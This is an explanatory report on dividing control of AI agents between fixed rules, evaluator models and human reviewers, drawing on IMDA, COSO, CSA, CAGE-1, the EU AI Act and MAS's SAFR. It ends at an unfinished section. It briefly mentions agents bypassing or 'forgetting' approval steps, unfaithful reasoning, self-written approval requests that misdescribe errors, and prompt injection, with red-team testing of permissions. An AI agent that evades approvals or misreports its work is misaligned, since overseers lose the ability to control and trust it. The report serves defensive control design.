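# How companies divide the control of AI agents between software, evaluating models and people, and whether the division works

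## AI agents, controls and the control matrix

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions in other software, such as searching a database, sending an email or preparing a payment. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork. A company that uses an agent is its deployer, whether it built or bought the agent, and must decide how to keep the agent's mistakes from doing damage. Deployers commonly assign some risks to fixed software rules, some to a second language model that judges what the agent does, and some to people.

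There is no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents by their common features: they do some planning and decision-making of their own, and they act over several steps towards a goal that a user has set.

### An agent in the accounts department

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent in its accounts department. Suppliers email invoices as PDFs. The agent reads each invoice, picks out the supplier, the amount and the bank details, compares them with the purchase order, edits the supplier's record if something has changed, and prepares a payment.

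The language model at the centre of the agent only produces text. Some of that text is a request to use a tool, which is a connection to other software, and the program around the model carries out the request. The accounts agent has three tools: a mail reader, the supplier database and the payment system. Permissions set what the agent can do with each tool. The agent might be able to read a supplier's record but not change it, or to prepare a payment but not release it. IMDA uses "action-space" for the range of actions that tools and permissions open to an agent, and "autonomy" for how much freedom the agent has to decide how to reach its goal. An agent that must follow a fixed procedure has little autonomy, but it can still do a lot of harm if its permissions are broad.

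If an accounts agent misreads an invoice total, the company pays the wrong sum, whereas a chatbot's misreading has no effect until somebody uses the number. *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions*, a February 2026 white paper from the consultancy IBM Promontory, argues that the risk for banks and insurers no longer lies only in a model's accuracy and data, because the system now also takes actions. An agent's mistake can also spread to later actions. If it saves the wrong account number in a supplier's record, every later payment to that supplier will go to the wrong account but look normal. How much a mistake matters depends partly on whether the company can undo the action. It can easily move a meeting booked for the wrong date, but it can't unsend an email to an outside party.

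### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

In this report, a control is any measure that prevents, detects or corrects an unwanted action. Auditors use the word more broadly. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) includes any action that manages risk and makes an organisation more likely to reach its goals. A preventive control stops an unwanted action before it takes effect, as when a payment system refuses an invoice number that it has already paid. A detective control, such as a monthly comparison of payments with purchase orders, finds the action afterwards. A corrective control repairs the damage or its cause, as when a company recovers an incorrect payment and fixes the rule that let it through.

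COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from a joint body of five accounting and auditing associations, describes a case of both detection and correction. A corporate accounting team used an AI process to record expenses that the company owed but had not yet paid, based on past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process did not detect the change and stopped recording that supplier's monthly expense. The team's month-end comparison of expected and actual figures, a detective control, caught the gap, but the books closed late and the next month needed an adjustment. The team then added alerts for changed billing patterns and a review of the process at every close.

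That is one reason to put prevention first. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US government's rulebook for its own agencies, now does so. Prevention matters even more for payments, because money that has left the account may not be recoverable.

### Guardrails, model-based evaluators and human reviewers

A guardrail is an automated check or limit that applies while the agent runs. Some guardrails contain trained models, but the simplest are fixed rules, which always give the same result for the same input. Fixed rules suit any risk that people can define exactly, such as a payment above €10,000, a bank account that is not on file or a repeated invoice number. These checks take a tiny fraction of a second and cost almost nothing to run. The main cost is writing the rules and keeping them up to date.

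If a deployer writes "never pay more than €10,000" into an agent's instructions, the limit depends on the model following them. IMDA recommends putting the limit in the surrounding system, so that the tool rejects the request whatever the model produces. One of its case studies describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Any such rule covers only what its author thought of, so a €10,000 limit would not stop a fraudulent €9,000 invoice with tidy paperwork.

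A model-based evaluator is a language model that judges another agent's action, output or log (the stored record of what the agent did). It suits risks that people can describe but cannot reduce to a rule, such as an invoice for something the supplier doesn't sell, or a reason for changing a record that doesn't match the email the agent cites. The compliance-software company Cyber Sierra, another of IMDA's cases, uses an evaluator on an agent that fills in security questionnaires. The evaluator checks whether an answer addresses the question, whether the evidence supports it and whether the agent made anything up. The agent then revises its answer, and the system ends the attempt if the answer has not passed both this check and a set of numerical scores within three rounds.

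An evaluator costs more than a rule because the deployer pays for a second model to read everything it judges. It is also slower, typically taking seconds to reach a verdict, and it can be wrong. COSO advises companies to treat generative AI output as a claim that needs checking, and an evaluator's verdict is such an output. COSO also sees a use for AI in checking AI, and suggests comparing results across independent models. Independence matters because two copies of one model may well misread the same smudged invoice in the same way.

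A human reviewer approves an action beforehand or examines it afterwards. Reviewers know things that never reach the agent's files, such as that a supplier has just merged with a competitor, and they can phone someone to find out more. But they are by far the slowest and most expensive layer. A review takes minutes if the reviewer is free and days if not. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". People also tend to trust an automated system too readily once it has been reliable for a while, which psychologists call automation bias.

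Most designs therefore try to hand human reviewers only the decisions that the automated layers can't settle, which is called escalation. In one of COSO's examples, an agent matches transactions and posts them to the accounts by itself only if its confidence score clears a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a queue, with enough context for a person to decide. If the company raises the threshold, the queue grows and reviewers have more work. The company also has to decide what happens when no reviewer is available. IMDA advises refusing the action by default.

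### Before, during and after

A person can review an agent's action before, during or after it. When approval is required first, the agent cannot send a payment, for example, until the reviewer agrees, so a good decision prevents a loss. But each approval delays the agent and takes the reviewer's time. Under live supervision, the agent keeps working while a person watches or waits for alerts, and the person can pause it. This is quicker, but agents act fast, and supervision works only if the person notices a problem and reacts before the action is complete. Review afterwards causes no delay, and the company can check a sample of actions instead of all of them. However, it can only detect errors that have already happened, and its value depends on what the company can still correct.

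IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, which combine these points in different proportions. At the strictest level, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent asks for approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can take over at any moment. At the third, it asks only at critical steps or failures, and IMDA's examples are deleting a database and making a payment above a preset amount. At the fourth, the agent doesn't ask for approval, and people may audit its work later. One agent can operate at different levels for different tasks. The wholesaler can let the accounts agent read invoices without approval but require approval for every change of bank account.

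### Performing a check and answering for it

A company cannot hold software accountable when, for example, a guardrail lets a bad payment through. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee those agents, stay accountable for what the agents do. COSO asks for a named owner for each AI tool who has the authority to change it and must answer for its results. It also recommends a responsibility assignment matrix, an ordinary management table that lists who does each piece of work separately from who is accountable for it.

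Even when a person does the checking, someone else may be responsible for whether the check works. A clerk may approve forty payments a day, for example, while the financial controller answers for whether that approval step works. COSO adds that whoever can change the AI's settings should not also approve its output, a separation accountants have long applied to cash. Otherwise a clerk could raise the limit to let a payment go through unseen.

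Large companies already have a scheme for dividing this kind of responsibility, which many call the three lines of defence. It was common in British finance by 2003, according to *The Three Lines in 2026*, a short history by the risk-software vendor Protecht, and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) spread it internationally from 2013. The IIA dropped the word "defence" in 2020, and its *Statements of Position* include a July 2026 version with the same core structure.

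The first line is the people who run a process and own its risks. In the example, that is the accounts payable manager, whose team uses the agent. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance or security, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. They might question whether €10,000 is a sensible limit, or test the evaluator with invented fraud cases. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the whole arrangement works and reports to the board. Under the IIA's 2020 text, internal audit stays independent by making no management decisions and giving no assurance on activities it was recently responsible for. An internal auditor who wrote the evaluator's instructions would therefore be a poor choice to audit the evaluator.

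The three lines are groups of people with different duties, and the three layers are kinds of check. A guardrail, an evaluator and a human reviewer can all belong to the accounts department, so a payment may pass all three checks without anyone outside the first line looking at it.

### A control matrix for the accounts agent

A control matrix is a table that lists, for each risk or action, the control that handles it, who or what performs that control, and who answers for it. To fill one in, a deployer needs some way of sorting actions. Before its agent went live, Dayos, a business-software company among IMDA's cases, scored every type of internal IT request on how bad an error would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It judged about 60% of requests, such as password resets, safe for the agent to settle with the user, and a reviewer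 audits a cross-section of these every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes.

The wholesaler's matrix might look like this.

| Action | Risk | Layer that checks | Timing | Evidence kept | Accountable person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Wrong amount or supplier | Fixed rule sends low-confidence readings and new invoice layouts to a human reviewer | Before the data enter the accounts | Invoice, extracted details, confidence scores | Accounts payable manager |
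| Pay €10,000 or less | Duplicate or incorrect payment | Fixed rule compares invoice, purchase order and past payments; human reviewer checks a sample | Before payment; sample monthly | Result of the comparison, payment record, sample findings | Accounts payable manager |
| Pay more than €10,000 | Large loss from a single error or fraud | Fixed rule holds the payment; human reviewer decides | Before payment | Invoice, request, decision, reviewer's name | Financial controller |
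| Change a supplier's bank account | Fraudster diverts payments | Fixed rule holds the change; human reviewer telephones the supplier on the number already on file | Before the change | Old and new details, note of the call | Supplier records manager |
| Make payments that break no rule but form an odd pattern | Split invoices, invented services, a repeated agent error | Model-based evaluator, which escalates to a human reviewer | While the agent works | Evaluator's verdict and reasons, reviewer's decision | Financial controller |
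| Delete a supplier record | Loss of payment history | Permissions refuse the agent; human reviewer deletes on request | Before deletion | Refused attempt, request, backup copy | Supplier records manager |

When a supplier's bank account changes, the fixed rule can detect the new number but not whether the supplier or a thief sent it, so the main control is the telephone call. An odd pattern can consist entirely of permitted payments. Suppose one supplier sends four invoices for €9,600 in a week, each with a matching purchase order. The rules permit each payment, and only a layer that looks at all four together can detect the pattern. The company could write a rule against split invoices after seeing the trick once, but it cannot write rules for every trick it has not seen. The agent has no permission to delete records, but if it may edit them, it could blank out every field in one, and the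 history would be just as lost.

The payment above the limit seems the most straightforward of the six, but it also rests on assumptions. The rule compares €10,000 with whatever amount the agent passes to the payment system. If the agent has misread €12,000 as €1,200, the rule works correctly but the payment never reaches a person. When a payment does reach the reviewer, much depends on what the reviewer does. COSO distinguishes a manager who approves an entry based only on the AI's output from one who redoes the match, in full or on a sample. The wholesaler's evidence column would record a decision and a name in both cases. A company can fill in the whole table without finding out whether each layer can do the job assigned to it.

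## What general frameworks and EU law assign to each layer

A company filling in a control matrix can get advice from governments and industry bodies, and in the EU some of the entries may become legal duties. Singapore's framework for AI agents is a detailed general guide with case studies from companies. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a large catalogue of AI controls. CAGE-1, a July 2026 proposal, sets out how to judge whether an agent is ready for use. The EU AI Act covers only some agents, but violations can lead to fines.

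These documents are good evidence of what regulators and industry bodies want companies to do, and the case studies add what some companies say they do. But they offer little evidence of whether a control works. To judge that, a company would need the control's catch rate, which is the share of unwanted actions reaching a layer that the layer detects. A list of recommended controls cannot provide that figure.

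### Singapore's preference for fixed limits

Singapore's government launched the framework at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry (MDDI) announcement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and added another case study in June.

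The framework has four parts, or "dimensions": assess and limit the risks before launch, make people accountable, put technical controls in place, and prepare the agent's users. A company should revisit these parts over time, for instance by reconsidering what the agent may do if monitoring detects something odd.

Under the first dimension, IMDA lists factors that make an agent riskier. Some make a mistake more damaging, such as access to sensitive data or the power to change records. Others make a mistake more likely, such as a complicated task or contact with outside material in which an attacker could hide instructions (prompt injection). The wholesaler's accounts agent has both kinds of risk factor, since it handles bank details and reads email from anyone who sends an invoice. Version 1.5 added to the list the complexity of the whole system and the use of an outside vendor's agent, which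 the company may be unable to inspect or control.

IMDA comes close to making its preference for limits in the surrounding software a rule for choosing a layer. Companies should use fixed limits first, especially for higher-risk actions, and use models for risks such as harmful content, which can appear in many forms. Where a limit is less reliable, they should add monitoring or human review to catch what gets through. Version 1.5 added the overview of control types and how to select them.

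Human approval depends on a fixed rule too, because something has to stop the agent until the person answers. In May 2026 IMDA applied its framework to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works through chat apps and launched with limited security controls. IMDA advised companies to enforce approvals through the system where possible, since an agent may bypass or "forget" an approval step that exists only in its instructions. Where the wholesaler's matrix assigns a decision to a human reviewer, that control therefore depends on the rule that holds the payment until the reviewer answers.

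The drug company MSD, which IMDA added in June, sorts its agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as permissions, data and human oversight. Agents at the low levels get quick approval, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those higher up go to a review of the company's IT architecture, with testing where appropriate. Before it allows the highest levels, MSD is installing software that enforces its policies while the agent runs, because it thinks the most autonomous agents need technical measures beyond monitoring.

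### Who does the work

IMDA splits the work among four groups. Senior decision makers set the agent's permitted uses, the limits on its data and the process for escalating problems. Product teams build the agent, test it, monitor it after launch and teach people to use it. Cybersecurity teams define the minimum guardrails and regularly attack the system to find weaknesses (red teaming). Users follow the usage policies, attend training and report faults.

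IMDA offers this only as an illustration, but it includes little independent checking. The product team monitors the system it built, and none of the four groups is internal audit. The security team provides some outside challenge, but it looks mainly for attacks, and an accounts agent can also do a lot of damage by misreading invoices.

PwC Singapore's arrangement for an agent that drafts parts of internal reports comes closer to the three lines of defence. A use case owner answers for responsible use and suitable human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls and access rights. PwC's AI Factory builds and monitors the application, and subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. IMDA's description doesn't mention an auditor, but PwC may have one under its wider governance framework.

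A company that buys its agent has less control over these matters. IMDA advises it to settle responsibilities in the contract and ask the vendor for features such as a log of tool calls and a separate identity for each agent. If the vendor can't supply them, the company should consider another product or give the agent less to do.

### When a person must approve

IMDA's four levels of human involvement range from approval of every action to an audit afterwards. For companies between those extremes, IMDA suggests four triggers for human approval. The first is a high-stakes action, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in medicine or law. The second is an irreversible action, such as permanent deletion, sending a message or making a payment. The third is atypical behaviour, such as picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can also set their own triggers,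 such as any purchase above a chosen amount.

A company can automate most of this with a list of tools and amounts. Detecting atypical behaviour is harder to automate, because the software needs a baseline of typical behaviour. The wholesaler could flag any invoice for more than twice a supplier's median amount, but a new supplier has no median, and a fraudster who has seen a supplier's past invoices would keep the amount close to the median.

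The triggers are also hard to reconcile with the levels. If payments are irreversible and irreversible actions need approval, a person should approve every payment the accounts agent makes. Yet IMDA's third level requires approval only above a preset amount, as does the wholesaler's matrix. IMDA leaves each company to decide how much risk it will tolerate. The wholesaler may reasonably decide it can bear an occasional loss of up to €10,000, but IMDA gives no method for calculating that figure.

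IMDA also advises that approval requests should be short and clear and should state the risk, perhaps with a confidence score. It warns against giving reviewers long logs or raw data, which they may struggle to decipher. For a simple action, such as accessing a database, the reviewer can approve or reject the request. For a complicated plan, it may be better to let the reviewer edit it before the agent starts. For a high-risk action, the company can require a written justification with the decision.

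This advice suits a busy reviewer, but it makes them depend on whoever writes the summary. If the accounts agent has matched an invoice to the wrong purchase order and then writes the request itself, the request will probably describe a good match. IMDA also notes that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did. A safer request for the wholesaler would show the invoice and the purchase order next to the agent's summary, so the reviewer could compare them without opening the log.

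Reviewers can also stop paying attention. Version 1.5 of the framework added two measurements to its safeguards against automation bias. The override rate is how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes, and a low rate may mean they are rubber-stamping. Response time is how long they take, and very quick answers may mean they are tired or too trusting. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

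The approval system can record both measurements automatically, but they are ambiguous. A reviewer who rejects one payment in 500 may be careless, or the agent may be wrong only once in 500 payments. To tell the difference, the company needs to know how many of the payments were wrong. It could find out by having somebody recheck a sample or by planting a few bad invoices. Without such a check, a reviewer could improve both numbers by waiting a minute and rejecting a payment at random.

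### Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards

IMDA wants companies to test before launch whether an agent completes its task, follows policy (including asking for human approval when it should), uses its tools correctly, and copes with errors and unusual cases. Companies should run each test many times, because an agent may act differently on the same input.

IMDA assigns fixed tests to structured tool calls. For example, a script can check whether the accounts agent called the payment tool with the right supplier and amount. A model or a person has to judge unstructured reasoning, such as the agent's explanation for accepting a strange invoice. The company also has to evaluate the whole run, since each step can be acceptable while the overall pattern is not. IMDA reports that current solutions use models or agents to evaluate other agents, with some human review.

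In one of the framework's cases, the consultancy Knovel tested the fixed permissions of an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, to find out whether users could get information they had no right to see. It used seven accounts and four business domains. A tester with an account limited to property data, for example, might gradually lead the conversation towards a hotel's quarterly revenue. Knovel then compared the answers with those an authorised account received. It also gave the agent partly correct system prompts (the agent's standing instructions) to see whether the agent would fill in the missing parts.

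Another case shows what people can learn from a detailed record. Google and several Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. In one use, an agent helped citizens apply for social assistance and was supposed to leave out irrelevant personal details, but in a significant number of cases it included them. The testers read the agent's reasoning step by step and found that its reasoning sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to submit everything it had. They could then write more specific instructions. But this trial had people assigned to study the agent's behaviour, and a company whose agent handles thousands of invoices cannot read every run that closely.

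IMDA recognises that agents act at machine speed and produce large logs. For monitoring after launch, it therefore puts automated layers between the logs and the person reviewing them. Fixed thresholds raise an alert when, for example, an agent attempts unauthorised access or calls the same tool too many times. Statistical methods look for runs that differ from the usual pattern. Other agents can watch the working agent and flag inconsistencies. The company should decide in advance how to respond to each alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may stop the agent until a person has looked at it.

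Under this design, people mostly see what the automated layers have flagged. IMDA says that some human review is useful for finding unexpected behaviour, but doesn't specify how much or how to choose which runs to review. It also recommends that companies make logs impossible to alter so that a record of a failure survives, but somebody still has to find the failure in the logs.

Testing and monitoring also go out of date when the system changes. Version 1.5 recommends that companies sort changes by risk. A small edit to a prompt may need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may call for a full one. For the wholesaler, a year of good results with one model is weaker evidence of how the agent will behave once the company has switched to another model.

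### Two coding assistants

IMDA's cases from Tencent and GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, both involve agents that write software. Tencent's engineers use CodeBuddy, which can plan, write, test and deploy code. By default, it can read files without approval. It needs approval to edit them, which expires at the end of the session. It also needs approval to run a command on the computer, which can be permanent for a project or command.

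When CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command, it explains the effects in plain language. For a database backup, it might explain that the command will copy and compress the data and leave the original unchanged. A monitor also checks for suspicious commands and can require new approval even if the developer has already approved the pattern. For example, if a developer has permanently approved a command that downloads a page of documentation, the monitor can require approval again when a later version also writes an unexpected file.

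A person's first permanent approval therefore covers a whole class of commands, which the monitor checks from then on. How well this works depends on how reliably the monitor spots a bad command that looks like an approved one, and the case study gives no figure for this. Tencent also lets each user or organisation set a project's default permissions, so that people don't get so many alerts that they ignore them. This is practical, but it may let a developer who is tired of approval requests decide how many to receive. COSO's advice to separate control of the settings from approval of the output would favour leaving the choice to the organisation.

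GovTech controlled the risk by limiting who could use its agents and what the agents could reach. In October 2025 it introduced two coding assistants, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech's own employees could use them, and only on systems that were not critical and held less sensitive data. The agents could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging, built a way to use approved MCP connections, and had testers attack the guardrails.

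The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published the case, extends access to developers in other agencies, and then to vendors and contractors. After the first phase, GovTech also began letting developers choose a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which the agent runs some commands without constantly asking for approval. GovTech said this was meant to reduce the mental load on the people who approve.

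Both organisations treated frequent approvals as a burden and gave more of the routine work to software. This supports IMDA's claim that people can't oversee everything, at least for coding, but it doesn't show whether the software caught what people would have caught. The companies in the framework described their own systems, so their accounts are weaker evidence than the findings of an outside body, such as UK supervisors. The numerical results in these cases are usually about time and money. Cyber Sierra's questionnaire agent cut a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, and Dayos saved $121,000 a year in software licences. Neither company reports how many of its agent's errors the checks missed.

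### The AI Controls Matrix and its owners

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a spreadsheet of security controls. The current version has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, up from 243 in the original (Bregkou 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). It lists each control's type, its owner, the stage of the system's life at which it applies and the threats it addresses.

The owner of a control is the company responsible for it. The Alliance's guidelines distinguish five roles: the model provider, the application provider, the orchestrated service provider, the cloud service provider and the AI customer. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* explains that some controls belong to one party and others are shared, much as cloud companies and their customers already divide security work. If the wholesaler bought its accounts agent, it would be the AI customer. If it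 built the agent on somebody else's model, it would also be the application provider and would be responsible for more controls.

This fills a gap in the wholesaler's matrix, which names only its own staff. If the agent's vendor updates the model and the agent starts misreading invoices, the accounts payable manager may be accountable for the payments but have no way to fix the cause. But a company that knows a control belongs to the vendor must still decide whether a rule, a model or a person should perform it, so it would need both tables.

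Bregkou also compares the catalogue with other frameworks. Of the 247 controls, 50 have a full counterpart in the EU AI Act, 112 a partial one and 85 none, because the Act covers matters such as transparency and human oversight and does not prescribe infrastructure security. In AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, 104 controls have no counterpart, and 97 of them are left to general security standards by design. Many of the Alliance's controls therefore concern data centres, encryption, staff devices and the like. The wholesaler needs those controls, but its agent can still pay the wrong supplier even when the server it runs on is secure.

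A company can assess itself by answering 320 questions and submit the answers to a public registry. A higher level of certification requires a third-party audit. The audit is better evidence because an outsider has checked that the controls exist, but those controls may still miss most of what they should catch.

### CAGE-1 and the moment before an action takes effect

In *CAGE-1*, Sure (2026) asks companies to prove that they controlled an action before it took effect, which Sure calls "Prebind Assurance". The wider proposal has 12 dimensions, including authority, tool safety, human oversight and how the agent behaves when something fails.

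In one of Sure's examples, a finance agent may draft a $75,000 payment, but the instruction must not be sent until the approval requirement has been met. Before that happens, the system checks who has the authority to approve the payment, which policy applies and whether the evidence is current. It then lets the payment through, holds it, narrows it, refuses it or escalates it to a person. It also records the decision and the reasons for it in a receipt. The company can later replay the request with one fact changed, such as an approver having lost the authority, to see whether the system refuses it.

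Sure's argument implies that a company may have complete logs, dashboards and records of human review and still let a forbidden payment out, because logs record what happened but do not stop it. In the terms of the wholesaler's matrix, a payment needs a preventive control, but a log supports a detective one. SAFR, a Singaporean design for financial agents, also checks actions before they run.

CAGE-1 scores each dimension on a five-level scale, with "uncontrolled" the lowest level and "manual" the next. A useful agent can still fail the assessment if its high-risk dimensions depend on manual work. Sure still wants people to make some decisions, but within a system that can enforce and record them. The wholesaler's phone call to a supplier would meet this requirement if the software blocked any change to the bank account until somebody had recorded the call.

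CAGE-1 is one author's proposal, so it is weaker evidence of common practice than a framework that dozens of companies commented on. But its method is more useful for finding out whether controls work. Sure asks companies to run scenarios with missing approvals, outdated information, conflicting policies and attempts to misuse tools. If the wholesaler ran 200 forbidden payments through its system in a test environment and the system stopped 188, the catch rate for those scenarios would be 94%. The wholesaler would still have to ask whether real errors and frauds resemble the invented ones.

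### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rules on logs and human oversight apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used to analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications, according to Euronews (2025). Paying suppliers is quite unlike these uses, so the rules probably wouldn't cover the wholesaler's accounts agent. They would probably cover a recruitment agent like the one X0PA describes in Singapore's framework if a company used it in the EU. X0PA's agent ranks candidates, but recruiters decide whom to shortlist and hire.

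The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under certain EU product laws. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26, which contain the main duties on logs and oversight.

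The Act will not apply to most high-risk systems that are on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Whether it applies to an existing agent may therefore depend on whether a new language model counts as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The EU AI Act divides duties between the deployer and the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market. Article 12 requires the provider to build in automatic logging that makes the system's operation traceable enough for its purpose. Article 14 also requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

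Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to do several things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar. A stop button suits a system that works slowly enough for someone to notice a problem. An agent that sends 200 rejection emails in a minute will often have finished before anyone presses the button, so the system would need to be designed to hold the emails before sending them.

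The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

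*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias. Article 14 requires the provider to enable reviewers to be aware of the bias, while Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention it. Yet the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer handles and how long they have for each. The provider can display a warning about over-reliance, but it can do little if the deployer expects a reviewer to make 300 decisions a day.

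A deployer needs more than an organisation chart to prove compliance. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asks for a named reviewer, their decision authority, the trigger for stepping in, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The wholesaler's matrix covers much of this but lists no one to take over when the financial controller is on holiday.

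None of these duties specifies how much of the log a deployer must read. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but it ties monitoring to the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions call for a monthly sample, a deployer could keep every log and have people read only a small part of them.

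## Singapore's design for checking financial agents' actions before they run

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper on checking each action by a financial agent before it runs. A bank that instead reads a monthly sample of its agents' logs may find a bad payment weeks after the money has gone. The design is called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), where runtime means the moment when an agent tries to act. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, counts eight companies among the white paper's co-authors, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa. Boksic writes for Treblle, which sells software that monitors traffic between programs and stands to gain from SAFR's success.

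SAFR comes close to turning a control matrix into software. Staff can forget to follow a matrix, so SAFR puts a program between the agent and the systems it acts on, and the program applies the matrix's rules to every proposed action. According to Fintech News Singapore, the design is for agents that take actions such as starting payments, submitting trading orders, approving credit or settling insurance claims. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* points out that a bank's usual checks on AI concern the model and its outputs. Months after approving a model, a bank may still need to know whether the agent should make a particular payment to a particular account.

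### One payment through the four components

Suppose the wholesaler's bank has adopted SAFR and runs the accounts agent as a service. The agent has read an invoice for €8,400 from a packaging supplier and proposes to pay it.

The system first needs a record of the proposed action, which SAFR calls the governance envelope. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes it as a single structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Here it would hold the amount, the supplier, the bank account and the reason for paying, which is that the invoice matches a purchase order. The envelope also includes an "action trace", which lists the tools the agent called, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed. All four SAFR components use the envelope.

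Before evaluating anything else, the system compares the agent with its entry in the bank's register. This works only if the bank can tell who or what is making a request. Boksic notes that an agent and a developer testing the same system may look identical in the logs. Treblle reports that 47% of APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests, handle requests without any authentication. Customers' own agents make identification harder. In The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, says that some people give agents the login details for their financial accounts, and advises against it. A bank would have no obvious way to distinguish an agent using a customer's login from the customer. In November 2026 MAS announced work on a "Know Your Agent" protocol, which would give banks information about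 the identity, authority and mandate of a customer's agent.

The controls repository holds the bank's rules, which come from its own policies, regulation, product terms and customers' mandates. A mandate is a grant of authority, with limits, that software can read. The wholesaler's mandate might let the agent pay suppliers already on file, up to €10,000 per payment. The bank could also limit how much any one agent can send in a day.

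The disposition engine then checks the payment against the rules that apply and selects one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. The €8,400 payment is within the mandate, the account is on file and the amount is normal for this supplier, so the engine lets it run.

The audit log stores the envelope, the mandate, the outcome, the rules applied, the basis for the outcome and the time each stage took. The system can add entries, but changing an old one leaves a sign of tampering. The white paper calls for the log to be independent of anyone with an interest in how people later describe the event. Boksic reads this as ruling out a log that the agent produces.

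### How the engine selects an outcome

Five factors guide the engine: whether the bank can reverse the action, how much money is at stake, how badly a mistake would affect the customer, how sensitive the matter is for regulators, and how unusual the action is. Each institution sets its own thresholds, so SAFR has no universal rule such as "escalate above €10,000". The bank's rules for supplier payments might look like this:

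| Outcome | What happens | A rule the bank might write |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | The engine blocks the payment | The agent is not registered, or the supplier's account is not on file |
| Escalate | The payment waits for a person | The amount is above €10,000, or this is the first payment to a new supplier |
| Auto-execute | The payment goes out without a person | The amount is €10,000 or less and normal for a known supplier |
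| Observe | The payment goes out, but the system flags it for monitoring | The amount is €10,000 or less but more than twice the supplier's median |

Deny suits rules with no legitimate exceptions. Choosing between escalate and observe is harder, because both deal with actions that might be fine. An escalated payment waits for a person to review it, whereas an observed payment goes through before the review. If the bank can reverse a transfer between two of a customer's own accounts the next morning, it loses little by observing. A payment to an outside supplier is much harder to recover, so the reversibility factor would favour escalation.

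Most of the design consists of fixed rules. Boksic reports that SAFR's generic controls, such as authorisation checks and exposure limits, are deterministic, while its AI-specific controls are often probabilistic. The AI-specific controls check such things as evidence quality and envelope integrity, and could include a model-based evaluator.

Akka's *Agentic AI for regulated finance*, a sales page for a platform that implements SAFR, calls the disposition engine deterministic. That is consistent with Boksic's account if a model produces a score and the engine applies a fixed threshold to it. For example, if the evaluator scores the evidence for an invoice at 0.82 and the bank's rule escalates anything below 0.90, the engine will always escalate that score. But the evaluator might give the same invoice 0.91 on another run, and the engine, applying the same rule, would not escalate it.

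### What the reviewer receives

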